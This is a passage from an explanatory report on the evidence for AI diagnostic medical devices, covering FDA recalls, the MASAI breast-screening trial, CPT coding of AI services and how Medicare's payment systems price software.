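Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorized AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%), and 109 of the recalls involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Makers began 43% of the recalls within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. They also recorded whether each device's FDA summary reported a test on past data, a prospective trial or no clinical validation. After adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty, they found that the odds of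 a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no validation.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024 and found that makers had recalled 43 of them. The data came from Windecker, Baj and colleagues' *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025), which recorded whether public documents reported a clinical performance study for each device.

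| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The link between clinical studies and fewer recalls in these raw rates weakened once Ren and colleagues accounted for other features of the devices. Devices with missing study information then had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of devices with a study. The credible interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are compatible with no difference.

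Hardware was a much stronger predictor. Makers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment and 2.1% of software-only devices. A CT scanner with built-in AI can be recalled for a faulty part that has nothing to do with the algorithm. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for whether a device included hardware, which may explain part of their result. Hardware may also help explain why publicly traded companies, which include the big scanner manufacturers, accounted for 92% of recalls in their study.

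The recall studies give only modest support to the idea that poorly validated tools are more likely to fail. They also can't measure benefit to patients, since a tool can work as described, never be recalled, and still not help anyone.

### What a large trial found

Sweden's MASAI trial is an example of stronger evidence. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (double reading). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening supported by Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. The program scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, two read those scored 10, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

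The table combines the cancer detection and workload results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the later results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| Result | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
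| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers and did 44% fewer readings, without a significant rise in false positives. But finding more cancers doesn't always help patients, because some grow too slowly to ever cause harm. Most of the additional cancers were invasive, and many were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Others were in situ, meaning they had not yet invaded the surrounding tissue. Radiologists found 68 of these with AI and 45 without, and about half of the increase was in high-grade cases, which are more dangerous.

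The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. This rate should fall if AI helps radiologists catch dangerous cancers earlier. It was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial showed that AI-supported screening did not raise the rate by more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

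In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel interpreted the detection results as a sign of real clinical benefit. That is reasonable, but the trial covered only one round of screening and did not measure deaths. According to AJMC (2026), the trial took place only in Sweden, the researchers did not record race or ethnicity, and less experienced radiologists might get different results. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told The ASCO Post that later screening rounds and cost-effectiveness still needed study.

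The reduction in workload also might not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram. The Swedish radiologists went from about two readings per woman to 1.15, still slightly more than one.

### The case against stricter FDA requirements

The main reply to critics of the FDA is that the 510(k) process was not meant to prove clinical benefit. It compares a new device with an older one and leaves hospitals, doctors and insurers to judge whether the new one is worth using. A diagnostic tool also affects health only through the treatment that follows, which its maker does not control.

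Stricter demands would also delay useful tools. MASAI began enrolling women in April 2021, and its main result appeared in January 2026, by which time a newer version of the software was available. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* (2026) compared the newer version with the one used in MASAI on Norwegian screening data. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older version to 87.1%. They performed about equally on interval cancers. Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a trial's software may be out of date by the time the trial ends.

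They nevertheless want companies to register prospective trials before clearance for all class II and class III AI devices. They propose a study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance, followed by a trial of at least 2,000 people that measures patients' health. The trial would not delay a tool's release, so the objection about delay applies mainly to the first study.

The fixed trial sizes are a weakness, though. At MASAI's detection rates, a trial with 1,000 women in each group would find about six cancers with AI and five without, a difference that could easily be chance. Even with 80,033 women, the difference in detection was not quite statistically significant, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. A trial of 2,000 could be large enough for a stroke tool, because stroke patients often die or become disabled, but it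 would be a waste of money for a screening tool.

Under the present rules, a company can sell a tool for years without finding out whether it helps patients. The defenders are right about the purpose of the 510(k), and a trial like MASAI for every product is unrealistic. That explains why the evidence is missing, but somebody still has to find out whether the tools help patients.

### Why insurers hesitate

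An insurer that knows only a tool's accuracy can't tell what benefit it would be paying for. It would pay a fee for every scan, although the result would change care for only some patients, and it would also pay for follow-up tests after false alarms. In the MASAI trial, AI support led to 83 more callbacks and 76 more cancers found, which is a very good ratio, and these figures can be used to estimate the cost of follow-up tests. Most tools have no comparable figures.

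The main studies of new devices may also include too few of the older and sicker people whom Medicare insures, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another law firm, King & Spalding, objects in *A Breakthrough for Breakthrough Device Coverage?* (2026) that CMS assumes without scientific evidence that devices work differently in Medicare patients. The objection is reasonable for devices in general, but CMS has more reason to worry about AI, because an algorithm can be less accurate on patients unlike those in its training data. Insurers can't check for this because so few subgroup results are available.

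Abulibdeh and colleagues partly blame insurers for the lack of trials, arguing that they cover cleared devices regardless of evidence on outcomes. This may be true of scanners with built-in AI, which clinics bill under existing codes, but insurers pay separately for few standalone AI programs. Makers of standalone programs have little income to fund a trial without coverage, and they may not get coverage without a trial.

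Medicare has one way around this, called coverage with evidence development, in which it pays for a device only for patients in an approved study. King & Spalding's lawyers doubt that the practice is legal and say CMS has failed for 20 years to end such arrangements on time.

RAPID would not change the legal test, but it would address the problem earlier by having CMS and the FDA agree with a company on its study before the study starts. CMS would then propose national coverage on the day the FDA authorizes the device, and could make that coverage final about 60 days later for class II devices. The coverage review now often ends nine to 12 months after authorization, according to HFMA, a healthcare finance association.

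Few AI diagnostic tools would be eligible. A device would need the FDA's breakthrough designation, authorization through the De Novo or premarket approval pathway, and a clinical study that enrolls Medicare patients. CMS would also accept a 510(k) device if its predicate was a very recent De Novo device. Newberger and Lenz think this study requirement is too narrow. It would exclude any tool whose maker had tested it only on stored scans.

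## How does a tool get a billing code, and what does the code leave undecided?

A clinic can bill separately for an AI diagnostic tool only if a code exists for the service the tool performs, and most tools have none. Changaris and Niameh (2026), in *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams*, report that outputs such as risk alerts generally match no existing billing code. A company can apply for a new code, but that usually takes one to two years, and each insurer then decides whether to pay and how much.

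### Applying to the panel

The American Medical Association's CPT Editorial Panel meets three times a year. Applications are due 12 weeks before each meeting, according to the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel process calendar*. The applicant, often a company or a medical specialty society, proposes wording for the code and presents evidence about the service. Other companies, insurers and medical societies can comment before the panel votes.

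The panel can accept a proposal, reject it or ask the applicant to try again. The AMA's *May 2026 Summary of Panel Actions* (2026) records that the panel rejected a code for software that classifies digital images of Pap tests, which screen for cervical cancer.

Billing code applications for software may soon need more detail. *Run, Don't Walk* (2026), a post on the policy consultant's blog Discoveries in Health Policy, describes a proposal to add many questions about software and its validation to the application for laboratory codes. The consultant expected matching questions for other services, including radiology, but found none on the agenda for the September 2026 meeting.

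### Temporary and permanent codes

According to the AMA's *Criteria for CPT® codes*, a service has to meet all of these conditions to get a permanent, or Category I, code:

- The FDA has cleared or approved every device and drug the service needs, where the law requires it.
- Many doctors or other qualified professionals across the United States perform the service.
- They perform it about as often as its intended use would suggest, so a service for a common condition should have a high volume.
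- The service is consistent with current medical practice.
- Published literature documents its clinical efficacy.

The requirements for a temporary, or Category III, code are much looser. *CPT Editorial Panel*, a guide from the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (AAOS), lists several kinds of support, any one of which is enough for the panel to consider a request. They include a study protocol, backing from the specialists who would use the service, and peer-reviewed American research. An applicant does not necessarily need FDA clearance or published evidence (Healio, 2009), so a company can get a code while it is still testing its product.

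Temporary codes last five years, and the AMA expects a service to earn a permanent code in that time. If it doesn't, the temporary code lapses unless the panel extends it. Companies use claims filed under a temporary code to show that a service is in widespread use, according to *Current Common Procedural Terminology (CPT) Coding Process* (2024).

Clinics seldom perform a service that insurers refuse to pay for, so a useful tool can reach the end of its five years with too few claims to qualify for a permanent code. The AMA's demand for published evidence is reasonable, since a permanent code signals that a service is established. Its demand for widespread use is harder to defend for software, because the number of claims may reflect insurers' decisions more than the tool's merit.

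### The calendar

The panel's calendar sets the earliest date a clinic can use a code. The dates below come from the AMA's *CPT® Editorial Panel Process* (2026) and *Early Release Schedule CPT® Category III Codes* (2024). The RUC, in the third column, is the committee that recommends prices to Medicare.

| Application due | Panel meeting | RUC meeting | Category III code usable | Category I code usable |
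|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2025 | February 5–7, 2026 | April 23–25, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| February 9, 2026 | April 30–May 2, 2026 | September 24–26, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| June 10, 2026 | September 17–19, 2026 | Winter 2026–27 | July 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |

A temporary code takes about 11 to 14 months from the application deadline, and a permanent one about 19 to 26 months. The deadline for the February 2027 meeting was November 2, 2026. If the pattern holds, a company that missed it can't get a permanent code before January 2029.

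Companies can overlap some of this wait with FDA review by applying for a temporary code early. They can't do this with a permanent code because it requires evidence that many clinicians already use the service.

### Assistive, augmentative and autonomous

The AMA sorts AI services into three classes, which applicants use to word their proposals. It introduced the scheme in 2021 and revised it in May 2026. The current definitions are in the AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, and the example codes come from a table in the 2025 edition, *Appendix S*.

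| Class | What the software returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Relevant data, without a new measure or a conclusion | 0764T and 0765T: assessing the risk of poor heart function from an electrocardiogram (ECG) |
| Augmentative | A new score, index or classification, without a conclusion | 75580: estimating from a CT scan how far a narrowed coronary artery restricts blood flow |
| Autonomous | A diagnosis or a specific recommendation, and sometimes an action | 92229: examining photographs of the retina and reporting a diagnosis |

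Autonomous software has three levels. At level I, a doctor has to accept or reject the recommendation. At level II, the software gives the doctor a chance to stop it before it acts. At level III, it starts treatment or another action automatically, and the doctor supervises and can intervene.

The classes depend on the output, so a simple formula and a large neural network that return the same score fall into the same class. The AMA does not define "AI" in the scheme.

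The boundary between assistive and augmentative outputs is still unclear in places. The AMA gives "risk for" as typical wording for an assistive output but lists risk scores among augmentative ones. A program that reports a 30% risk of heart failure could arguably belong in either class.

The difference matters because the AMA now expects more evidence for augmentative software. The software's output should match a measure that doctors already use, or, if the measure is new, the developer should show that it affects how doctors manage patients. Accuracy on old scans is often enough for a 510(k) but may not be enough for this label.

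### Why the label affects doctors' pay

Medicare's price for a doctor's service has three parts, which cover the doctor's work, the expense of running the practice, and malpractice insurance. Dogra, Silva and Rajpurkar (2024) explain in *Reimbursement in the age of generalist radiology artificial intelligence* that the work part is zero for LumineticsCore (formerly IDx-DR), billed under code 92229, because the tool diagnoses eye disease without a doctor. Any payment has to come from the other parts, mainly practice expense.

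Assistive software leaves the interpretation to the doctor, who may already receive a fee for it under an older code. A radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool's marks on it may get the same fee as one who reads it without them. Insurers can defend paying the same fee if the software saves time. Dogra and colleagues point out that some software adds to reading time, as older detection programs for mammograms did.

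The 2026 revision affected augmentative tools most. Under the earlier version, these services always required a doctor's interpretation and report, which gave doctors a reason to ask for a separate fee. The AMA now says existing codes typically cover the doctor's work. For example, a doctor may consider the software's score during an office visit and bill for the visit. The software can still have its own code, but the doctor may earn nothing extra for using the result.

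The wording of each code also matters. AAPC, an association of medical coders, describes 0993T, a 2026 code for estimating heart risk from the fat around blood vessels, as including interpretation and a report by a doctor or other qualified professional. An insurer therefore has identifiable work to value.

### The codes in 2026

About 33 AI codes were available in 2026, judging by the AMA's announcement that its 2027 edition adds ten for a total of 43. Most are temporary codes, which end in T. The table lists codes for diagnostic uses, drawn from Dogra and colleagues, AAPC and the AMA's *CPT codes offer the language to report AI-enabled health services* (2025).

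| Code | Service | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 92229 | Automated diagnosis from retinal photographs | Autonomous |
| 75580 | Estimate of coronary blood flow | Augmentative |
| 0764T, 0765T | Risk of poor heart function from an ECG | Assistive |
| 0731T | Analysis of facial features | Augmentative |
| 0857T | Breast imaging with light and sound | Augmentative |
| 0877T–0880T | Analysis of chest images | Augmentative |
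| 0898T | Analysis for image-guided prostate biopsy | Augmentative |
| 0902T | ECG measurements | Augmentative |
| 0932T | Heart ultrasound measurement | Augmentative |
| 0993T | Heart risk from fat around blood vessels, with a heart CT at the same time | Augmentative |

The AMA's *288 new CPT codes cover digital health, AI and more* describes other codes added for 2026. They cover software that assesses plaque in the coronary arteries from CT scans, predicts whether burn wounds will heal, and detects poor heart function from heart sounds and electrical signals.

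Nearly all of these codes name one narrow task. That suits a program that measures one thing, but it is awkward for a model that checks a scan for dozens of findings. Dogra and colleagues suggest that the panel could create one code for a whole set of AI tasks on a scan, a series of codes for increasing levels of help, or modifiers, which are short additions to an existing code. Modifiers would be the easiest to expand, because the panel would not need a new code for every finding.

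The AMA is also considering a new category of codes, tentatively called Clinically Meaningful Algorithmic Analyses. It would cover services in which software turns data such as images or lab tests into a medically useful result, even when no doctor takes part at the time. Richard Frank, a member of the panel, has said that CPT codes mainly serve to describe a doctor's work, and autonomous software doesn't fit that purpose well. The AMA had not released the new category by early July 2026, according to Discoveries in Health Policy, which expected details that summer or the following winter.

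### From code to price

Most new permanent codes go next to the Relative Value Scale Update Committee (RUC), which the AMA runs with the medical specialty societies. The committee recommends how much each service should be worth relative to others.

After the February 2026 panel meeting, for example, the AMA wrote to specialty societies on February 9 to ask which wanted to help value the new codes. They had until February 18 to reply. Interested societies then survey members who perform the service, and their recommendations were due on March 31. The RUC met in late April. It sends its own recommendations to CMS, which proposes prices in the summer and finalizes them in the autumn.

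CMS doesn't have to accept the recommendations, but it usually does. Dogra and colleagues put the historical acceptance rate at about 90%. For 2027, CMS proposed to accept 88% of them, according to the AMA's *2027 Medicare Physician Payment Schedule and Quality Payment Program Proposed Rule Summary* (2026).

Surveys of doctors work poorly for software because much of its cost is the developer's fee rather than a doctor's time. How CMS handles that fee is a separate problem.

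Temporary codes usually skip the RUC. Medicare's regional contractors set the payment instead, an arrangement called contractor pricing. Two clinics can therefore receive different amounts for the same analysis if different contractors process their claims. CMS can also leave the pricing of a permanent code to the contractors when it has too little information to set a national price.

### From price to payment

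Even when a billing code has a price, insurers still have to decide whether to cover the service. In Medicare, regional contractors make that decision for most services. Dogra and colleagues list evidence that insurers may consider, including safety, comparison with standard care, cost-effectiveness and how often doctors use the service. Getting coverage may require more evidence about patients' health than getting a code does.

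Local decisions help a new company because it can win coverage from one contractor without persuading all of Medicare. But each favorable decision applies only to clinics in that contractor's region, so Medicare may pay for the tool at some of a hospital chain's sites and not at others.

Commercial insurers can refuse to cover a whole category of codes. UnitedHealthcare's *Category III Codes*, a policy for its commercial plans, generally treats services with temporary codes as "experimental, investigational, or unproven" because of the codes' purpose. The insurer publishes a separate policy for its Medicare Advantage plans, which must cover what traditional Medicare covers.

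This policy is understandable, because the panel can grant a temporary code before anyone has shown that a service works. But under it, a new code can make claims easier to refuse, because an insurer's claims system can recognize the code and reject the claim automatically, without anyone looking at the evidence for that particular tool.

Suppose a heart clinic uses an ECG program with a temporary code on 100 patients in a month and pays the developer $30 for each analysis. Forty patients have commercial insurance, and their insurers reject the claims as investigational. The other 60 have Medicare, and the regional contractor decides that the analysis is not reasonable and necessary. The clinic still receives its normal payment for the ECGs, but it loses the $3,000 it spent on the analyses. The developer can count the 100 claims as evidence of use, but the clinic has little reason to continue.

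### Faster coverage for Breakthrough devices

CMS has tried several times to shorten the wait for coverage of devices with the FDA's Breakthrough designation. A rule it repealed in November 2021 would have given these devices national coverage for up to four years, starting as early as the day of authorization.

In 2024 CMS introduced a more limited route called Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies. Dogra and colleagues report that CMS expected to accept up to five candidates a year and aimed to finish a national coverage determination within six months of FDA authorization. The first nomination deadline was October 31, 2024.

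There are only five places a year for the hundreds of devices with the designation, and AI tools compete for those places with implants and other treatments. A company also has to start preparing before authorization, so the route is of little use for a tool already on sale.

The RAPID route that CMS proposed in August 2026 would be quicker and would not have the limit of five a year, but most AI diagnostic tools would not be eligible.

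Faster coverage would also make the coding calendar a bigger problem. A device could have national coverage two months after authorization and still lack a CPT code if its maker applied late. CMS can issue its own codes to fill such a gap, and in 2026 it began to question whether Medicare should depend on the AMA's codes at all.

### Who should keep the codes

Federal rules require clinics to use CPT codes together with codes that CMS maintains. In July 2026, as part of its proposed Physician Fee Schedule for 2027, CMS asked the public for evidence about this arrangement. CRD Associates' *CY 2027 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule Proposed Rule Summary* reproduces its questions. CMS asked:

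- what harm the AMA's "monopoly" over CPT licences has caused
- whether the panel considers medical necessity when it creates codes
- what could replace CPT in the national standard, or compete with it
- how to make the coding and pricing process more objective
- whether Medicare could pay for procedures with the codes hospitals use for inpatient care, perhaps grouped into larger bundles.

CMS argued that the law on electronic health claims does not itself require CPT. That requirement comes from a regulation, which the government could change without Congress.

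The same proposal contained several new CMS codes. CMS also asked for comments on replacing 17 CPT codes for remote patient monitoring with four of its own.

The main argument for change is that the societies that advise on the value of a service have a conflict of interest, because they represent the doctors who earn money from it. MedPAC, an independent body that advises Congress on Medicare, has raised this concern for almost 20 years, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *CMS Releases Physician Fee Schedule Rule* (2026). CMS also suggested that the process may have favoured treating illness over preventing it. Critics object to the licences too, because clinics and software companies have to pay a private association to use codes that the government requires.

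The AMA answers that medicine needs a common language that doctors control. It describes the panel as open, independent and informed by evidence, with contributions from insurers and government agencies. Its digital medicine committee reserves a seat for the FDA, and CMS staff attend informally. The AMA warned of unnecessary confusion from a proposal to keep an older way of billing for maternity care through CMS codes. A separate Medicare system could also lead clinics to bill the same service differently for Medicare than for everyone else.

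In the same proposal, CMS identified ten laboratory codes as pure software analysis by reading their descriptions. According to Discoveries in Health Policy, it almost certainly selected some of them in error.

The final rule, issued on November 4, 2026, did not settle the dispute. The request for information changed nothing by itself, and CMS had left any new coding standard to future rules. Clinics will still use CPT in 2027. CMS did adopt more billing arrangements of its own, including two codes for planning future care with patients and separate billing for group medical appointments. It also changed its add-on payment for complex office visits and introduced new modifiers from January 1, as Littrell (2026) reports in *Medicare's final 2027 fee schedule cuts pay*. These changes don't create codes for AI diagnostic tools.

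The conflict-of-interest argument is stronger against the RUC than against the panel. The RUC recommends how much Medicare should pay, while the panel mainly decides how to describe a service. CMS could therefore keep the AMA's codes and find another way to set values. It already has the final say on Medicare's prices, although it rarely overrules the RUC.

CMS codes appeal to AI companies mainly because they are faster to get. CMS proposed its code for group appointments in July 2026 for use in January 2027, less than six months later. A permanent CPT code takes at least three times as long. But a code that only Medicare recognizes would not help a clinic whose patients have commercial insurance, and even with a faster code, the company would still have to prove that insurers should cover its tool.

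## How does Medicare set a price for software?

Medicare sets most prices by adding up the staff time, supplies and equipment a clinic uses to deliver a service. This works badly for software because developers spend most of their money before the first sale. For example, a developer might spend $20 million building and testing a diagnostic program, then $1 on computing for each scan it analyses. The average cost would be $201 per use if clinics used the program 100,000 times, but $21 if they used it a million times.

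It isn't obvious which of these figures Medicare should pay. If it paid $1 per use, the developer would never recover its investment. To pay the average cost, CMS would have to predict how often clinics will use the program, which depends partly on what CMS pays. CMS could reimburse clinics for whatever the developer charges, but then the developer would in effect set Medicare's price.

A hospital's own cost per use is also hard to determine. Some developers charge a "per-click" fee, while others sell unlimited-use subscriptions. A hospital with a $60,000 annual subscription pays $60 per use if it runs the program 1,000 times a year and $20 if it runs it 3,000 times. Auble (2026), writing for the law firm Reed Smith, reports that CMS has repeatedly asked how payment systems based on material resources should value such technologies.

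Medicare has no single answer, partly because it pays for the same tool through different systems in different places:

| Where the clinic uses the tool | Price system | What Medicare pays for | How software can earn extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's office | Physician Fee Schedule | Each service | Through its own code and price |
| Hospital outpatient department | Outpatient payment system | Each service, at the rate for a group of similar services | Through separate payment, unless CMS packages it |
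| Hospital stay | Inpatient payment system | The whole stay | Through a temporary add-on payment |

### Doctors' offices

The Physician Fee Schedule gives each service a number of relative value units for the doctor's work, for practice expense and for malpractice insurance. CMS multiplies each number by an index of local costs, adds up the results, and converts the total into dollars:

> Payment = (work units × work index + practice expense units × practice expense index + malpractice units × malpractice index) × conversion factor

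The final conversion factor for 2027 is $32.6286, down 2.31% from $33.4009 in 2026, according to Kent's *The 2027 physician fee schedule final rule*. It fell mainly because Congress had raised the factor by 2.5% for 2026 only. Clinicians in certain payment models that hold them accountable for quality and cost get a slightly higher factor of $32.9548.

Here is the calculation for an invented imaging service in an area with average costs and in an expensive city. The units and indexes are illustrative, but the conversion factor is the real 2027 figure.

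| | Units | Index, average area | Index, expensive city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Practice expense | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Malpractice | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Total after adjustment | | 3.85 | 4.48 |
| Payment | | $125.62 | $146.18 |

The same service in the average area would have earned $128.59 in 2026.

Most of the payment in this example is for practice expense, and a software fee would also have to fall under it. CMS calculates practice expense units from direct and indirect costs. It recognizes three kinds of direct cost for a service: the time of nurses and technicians, the supplies used up in a patient's visit, and the minutes of equipment use. Indirect costs, such as rent and billing staff, belong to the whole practice, and CMS divides them among services mainly according to each service's direct costs and doctor's work.

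A developer might charge $30 each time its program analyses a scan. Equipment is the closest match for this fee, which buys neither staff time nor a physical supply. But CMS prices equipment by spreading the purchase price over the minutes a practice will use it. A $10,000 workstation that lasts five years and runs for 75,000 minutes a year costs under 3 cents a minute, or about 27 cents for a ten-minute analysis, before interest and maintenance. This calculation doesn't work for a per-use fee, which has no purchase price, lifespan or running time.

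CMS has generally treated software licences as indirect rather than direct costs. Even if a clinic owes the developer $30 for a licence, its payment for indirect costs depends on the staff time, supplies, equipment and doctor's work in the service. A service in which software makes the diagnosis without a doctor includes no doctor's work and little staff time, so the clinic is paid little for indirect costs. The formula therefore pays a clinic more for a service that takes a lot of staff time than for software that replaces that time.

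CMS can work around the formula. It can treat the software fee as a supply and price it from the developer's invoices, but these show what the developer charged rather than what the software cost to provide. It can also use a crosswalk, which copies the units of another service that seems to need similar resources, but the price then depends on which service CMS picks.

Any price CMS sets for software partly reduces what it pays for other services. If changes to relative value units would raise or lower Medicare spending by more than $20 million, the law requires CMS to offset the difference. For 2027, CMS did this by lowering the conversion factor by 0.12%, though in July it had expected to raise it by 0.53%. Assigning high relative value units to software could therefore reduce what Medicare pays for office visits, and doctors who don't use AI would have reason to object.

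A falling conversion factor is also a problem for a clinic that pays a fixed fee. If CMS set 0.90 units for a licence, those units would be worth $30.06 in 2026 and $29.37 in 2027, but the developer would not have to lower its fee to match.

### Hospital outpatient departments

In a hospital outpatient department, Medicare pays the hospital for its costs and pays the doctor separately under the Physician Fee Schedule. CMS puts services into groups called ambulatory payment classifications, each containing services that are medically similar and cost about the same. All the services in a group earn the same amount:

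> Payment = the group's relative weight × the outpatient conversion factor

CMS then adjusts part of the payment for local wages. It bases the weights on the cost of each service, which it estimates from hospital claims. The claims list charges rather than costs, so CMS multiplies each charge by a ratio of costs to charges for that type of department.

CMS's cost estimate for software can be far off. If a hospital charges $200 for an analysis and its radiology department has a cost-to-charge ratio of 0.25, CMS records a cost of $50, even if the hospital paid the developer $80. Hospitals often mark up expensive items less than cheap ones, and the department's average ratio doesn't account for this difference.

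### New technology groups

When a service is too new for CMS to estimate its cost from claims, CMS can put it in a new technology group. Each group covers a range of costs, and its services don't need to have anything else in common. The payment is the midpoint of the range. For example, CMS put a new code for assessing coronary plaque in the $901 to $1,000 group, with a 2026 rate of $950.50, according to the American College of Cardiology's *Highlights From the 2026 Hospital OPPS Final Rule* (2025).

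A service can stay in such a group until CMS has enough claims to move it to an ordinary one, but its rate can change before then. The same summary describes a type of heart scan for which the hospital had received $1,850.50. CMS proposed a rate of $1,750.50 for 2026, then lowered it to $1,550.50 in the final rule after looking at newer cost data.

New technology groups suit software better than ordinary groups because CMS doesn't have to find a scan or procedure that resembles it. They also give developers a known rate while they look for customers. But the method depends on estimates of what hospitals pay, which are unreliable when there are few claims. When hospitals bill a service fewer than 100 times a year, CMS can use up to four years of claims and choose the highest of three kinds of average. This protects services that few hospitals use from sudden cuts, but it doesn't correct for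 misleading charges.

### How packaging removes a payment

CMS gives every outpatient code a status indicator, a short label that tells hospitals when it will pay. These are the main ones for software:

| Indicator | What the hospital receives |
|---|---|
| S | The full payment, whatever else it bills |
| T | The full payment for the most expensive procedure, and usually half for any others |
| Q1 | A payment only if it bills no other major service for the patient that day |
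| N | Nothing extra in any case |

Hospitals often lose the payment for a Q1 code when they use the tool in the most natural way, on the same day as the test it analyzes. For example, a hospital might pay a developer $40 per scan for a program that looks for weak bones on CT scans and has a payment rate of $60. If a doctor asks for an analysis of last month's scan, the hospital bills only for the program and keeps $20 after paying the developer. If the hospital runs the same analysis on the day of the scan, it receives its normal payment for the CT and nothing for the program, so it loses $40 on the program.

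CMS uses packaging because paying extra for every program would let hospitals add one after another to each scan and give developers little reason to keep their prices low. Packaging gives the hospital a fixed amount and lets it decide which extras are worth buying.

CMS counts the hospital's charges for both the scan and the packaged program when it calculates the scan's weight, so the program's cost should eventually raise the rate for the scan. The rate rises very little, however, when few hospitals have the program. If hospitals use a $40 program on 5% of scans, the average cost of a scan rises by $2. Medicare then pays about $2 more for every scan, including those at hospitals that never bought the program, while hospitals that did are still about $38 short each time they use it.

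A clinic's budget for packaged software also depends on what Medicare pays for the scan itself. CMS's proposed outpatient rule for 2027 would lower the payment for scans without contrast dye at many off-campus hospital clinics to match what Medicare pays doctors' offices. In *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet on the proposal, CMS estimated that this would save the part of Medicare that covers outpatient care $260 million in the first year. A clinic that earns less from X-rays and CT scans has less money for software that brings in no extra payment.

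### Hospital stays

Medicare pays a fixed amount for most hospital stays. CMS assigns each stay to a group based mainly on the patient's diagnosis and procedures, and gives each group a weight. The basic payment is the hospital's base rate multiplied by this weight, with adjustments for factors such as local wages and teaching. For example, a hospital with a base rate of $7,000 receives $10,500, before adjustments, for a stay with a weight of 1.5. The payment is the same whether or not the hospital uses AI tools during the stay.

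This gives the hospital a reason to buy a tool that shortens stays or prevents complications, because it keeps the savings. It has less reason to buy a tool that improves patients' health after they leave.

A new technology add-on payment is a temporary exception. Under the usual rules, a technology has to be new, usually meaning that it has been on the market for less than two or three years. It has to raise the cost of treating patients enough to make the standard payment inadequate. The applicant also has to show that it substantially improves care compared with existing options. If CMS approves it, the add-on for each stay is the smaller of two amounts:

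> Add-on payment = the smaller of (65% of the technology's cost) and (65% of the amount by which the stay's cost exceeds the standard payment)

For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, CMS approved an add-on payment for Aidoc's CARE Multi-Triage CT Body, triage software built on a foundation model. Imaging Technology News' *CMS to Reimburse AI Triage Solution Built on CT Diagnostic Foundation Model* (2026) describes its use for a broad set of urgent findings on CT scans.

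CMS uses the name BriefCase-Triage and set a maximum of $137.53 per case, according to the *FY2027 IPPS Final Rule Detailed Summary*. Since this is 65% of the average cost, the average cost must be about $211.58. A hospital that pays the average therefore covers at least $74.05 itself. For a stay with a standard payment of $12,000, the add-on works like this:

| Cost of the stay, including the software | Amount above the standard payment | 65% of that amount | Add-on payment |
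|---|---|---|---|
| $11,800 | None | None | None |
| $12,100 | $100 | $65.00 | $65.00 |
| $12,500 | $500 | $325.00 | $137.53 |

The hospital gets the maximum add-on only if the stay costs at least $211.58 more than the standard payment. It gets nothing if the stay costs less than Medicare paid, even if that is because the software found a dangerous blood clot and the patient went home sooner. So a tool that saves the hospital money can reduce the add-on the hospital receives for using it.

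The add-on also covers only inpatients with traditional Medicare, while triage software may read every body CT in the emergency department, including those of younger patients and people who go home the same day. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 patients a year, and 1,500 of them are inpatients with traditional Medicare. If 600 of those stays cost enough for the full add-on, the hospital receives $82,518, or about $8 for each scan the software read.

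Hospitals claim the add-on by recording procedure code XEZ5XKC, which belongs to the inpatient coding system, not CPT. Billing staff therefore have to know that the software ran, although it works in the background and may never appear in the doctor's notes.

The amounts are small by the program's standards. The American College of Radiology reports that CMS expects payments for cases involving new technology to rise by about $779 million in fiscal 2027, mostly because of add-on approvals. If hospitals claimed the maximum for 100,000 Aidoc cases, the total would be about $13.8 million.

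When an add-on payment ends, CMS expects the payment weights for stays that use the technology to reflect its cost. This is plausible for a new implant that costs $20,000. But a $212 program used in a minority of stays will hardly change the weight, so hospitals will have to pay for nearly all of it from the fixed payment.

### The end of the easier route

Devices with the FDA's Breakthrough designation had an easier way to get a Medicare add-on payment. Applicants had to show that the technology was costly enough, but not that it was new or substantially improved care, as the California Hospital Association's *HPA Summary of FY 2027 IPPS LTCH Final Rule* (2026) explains.

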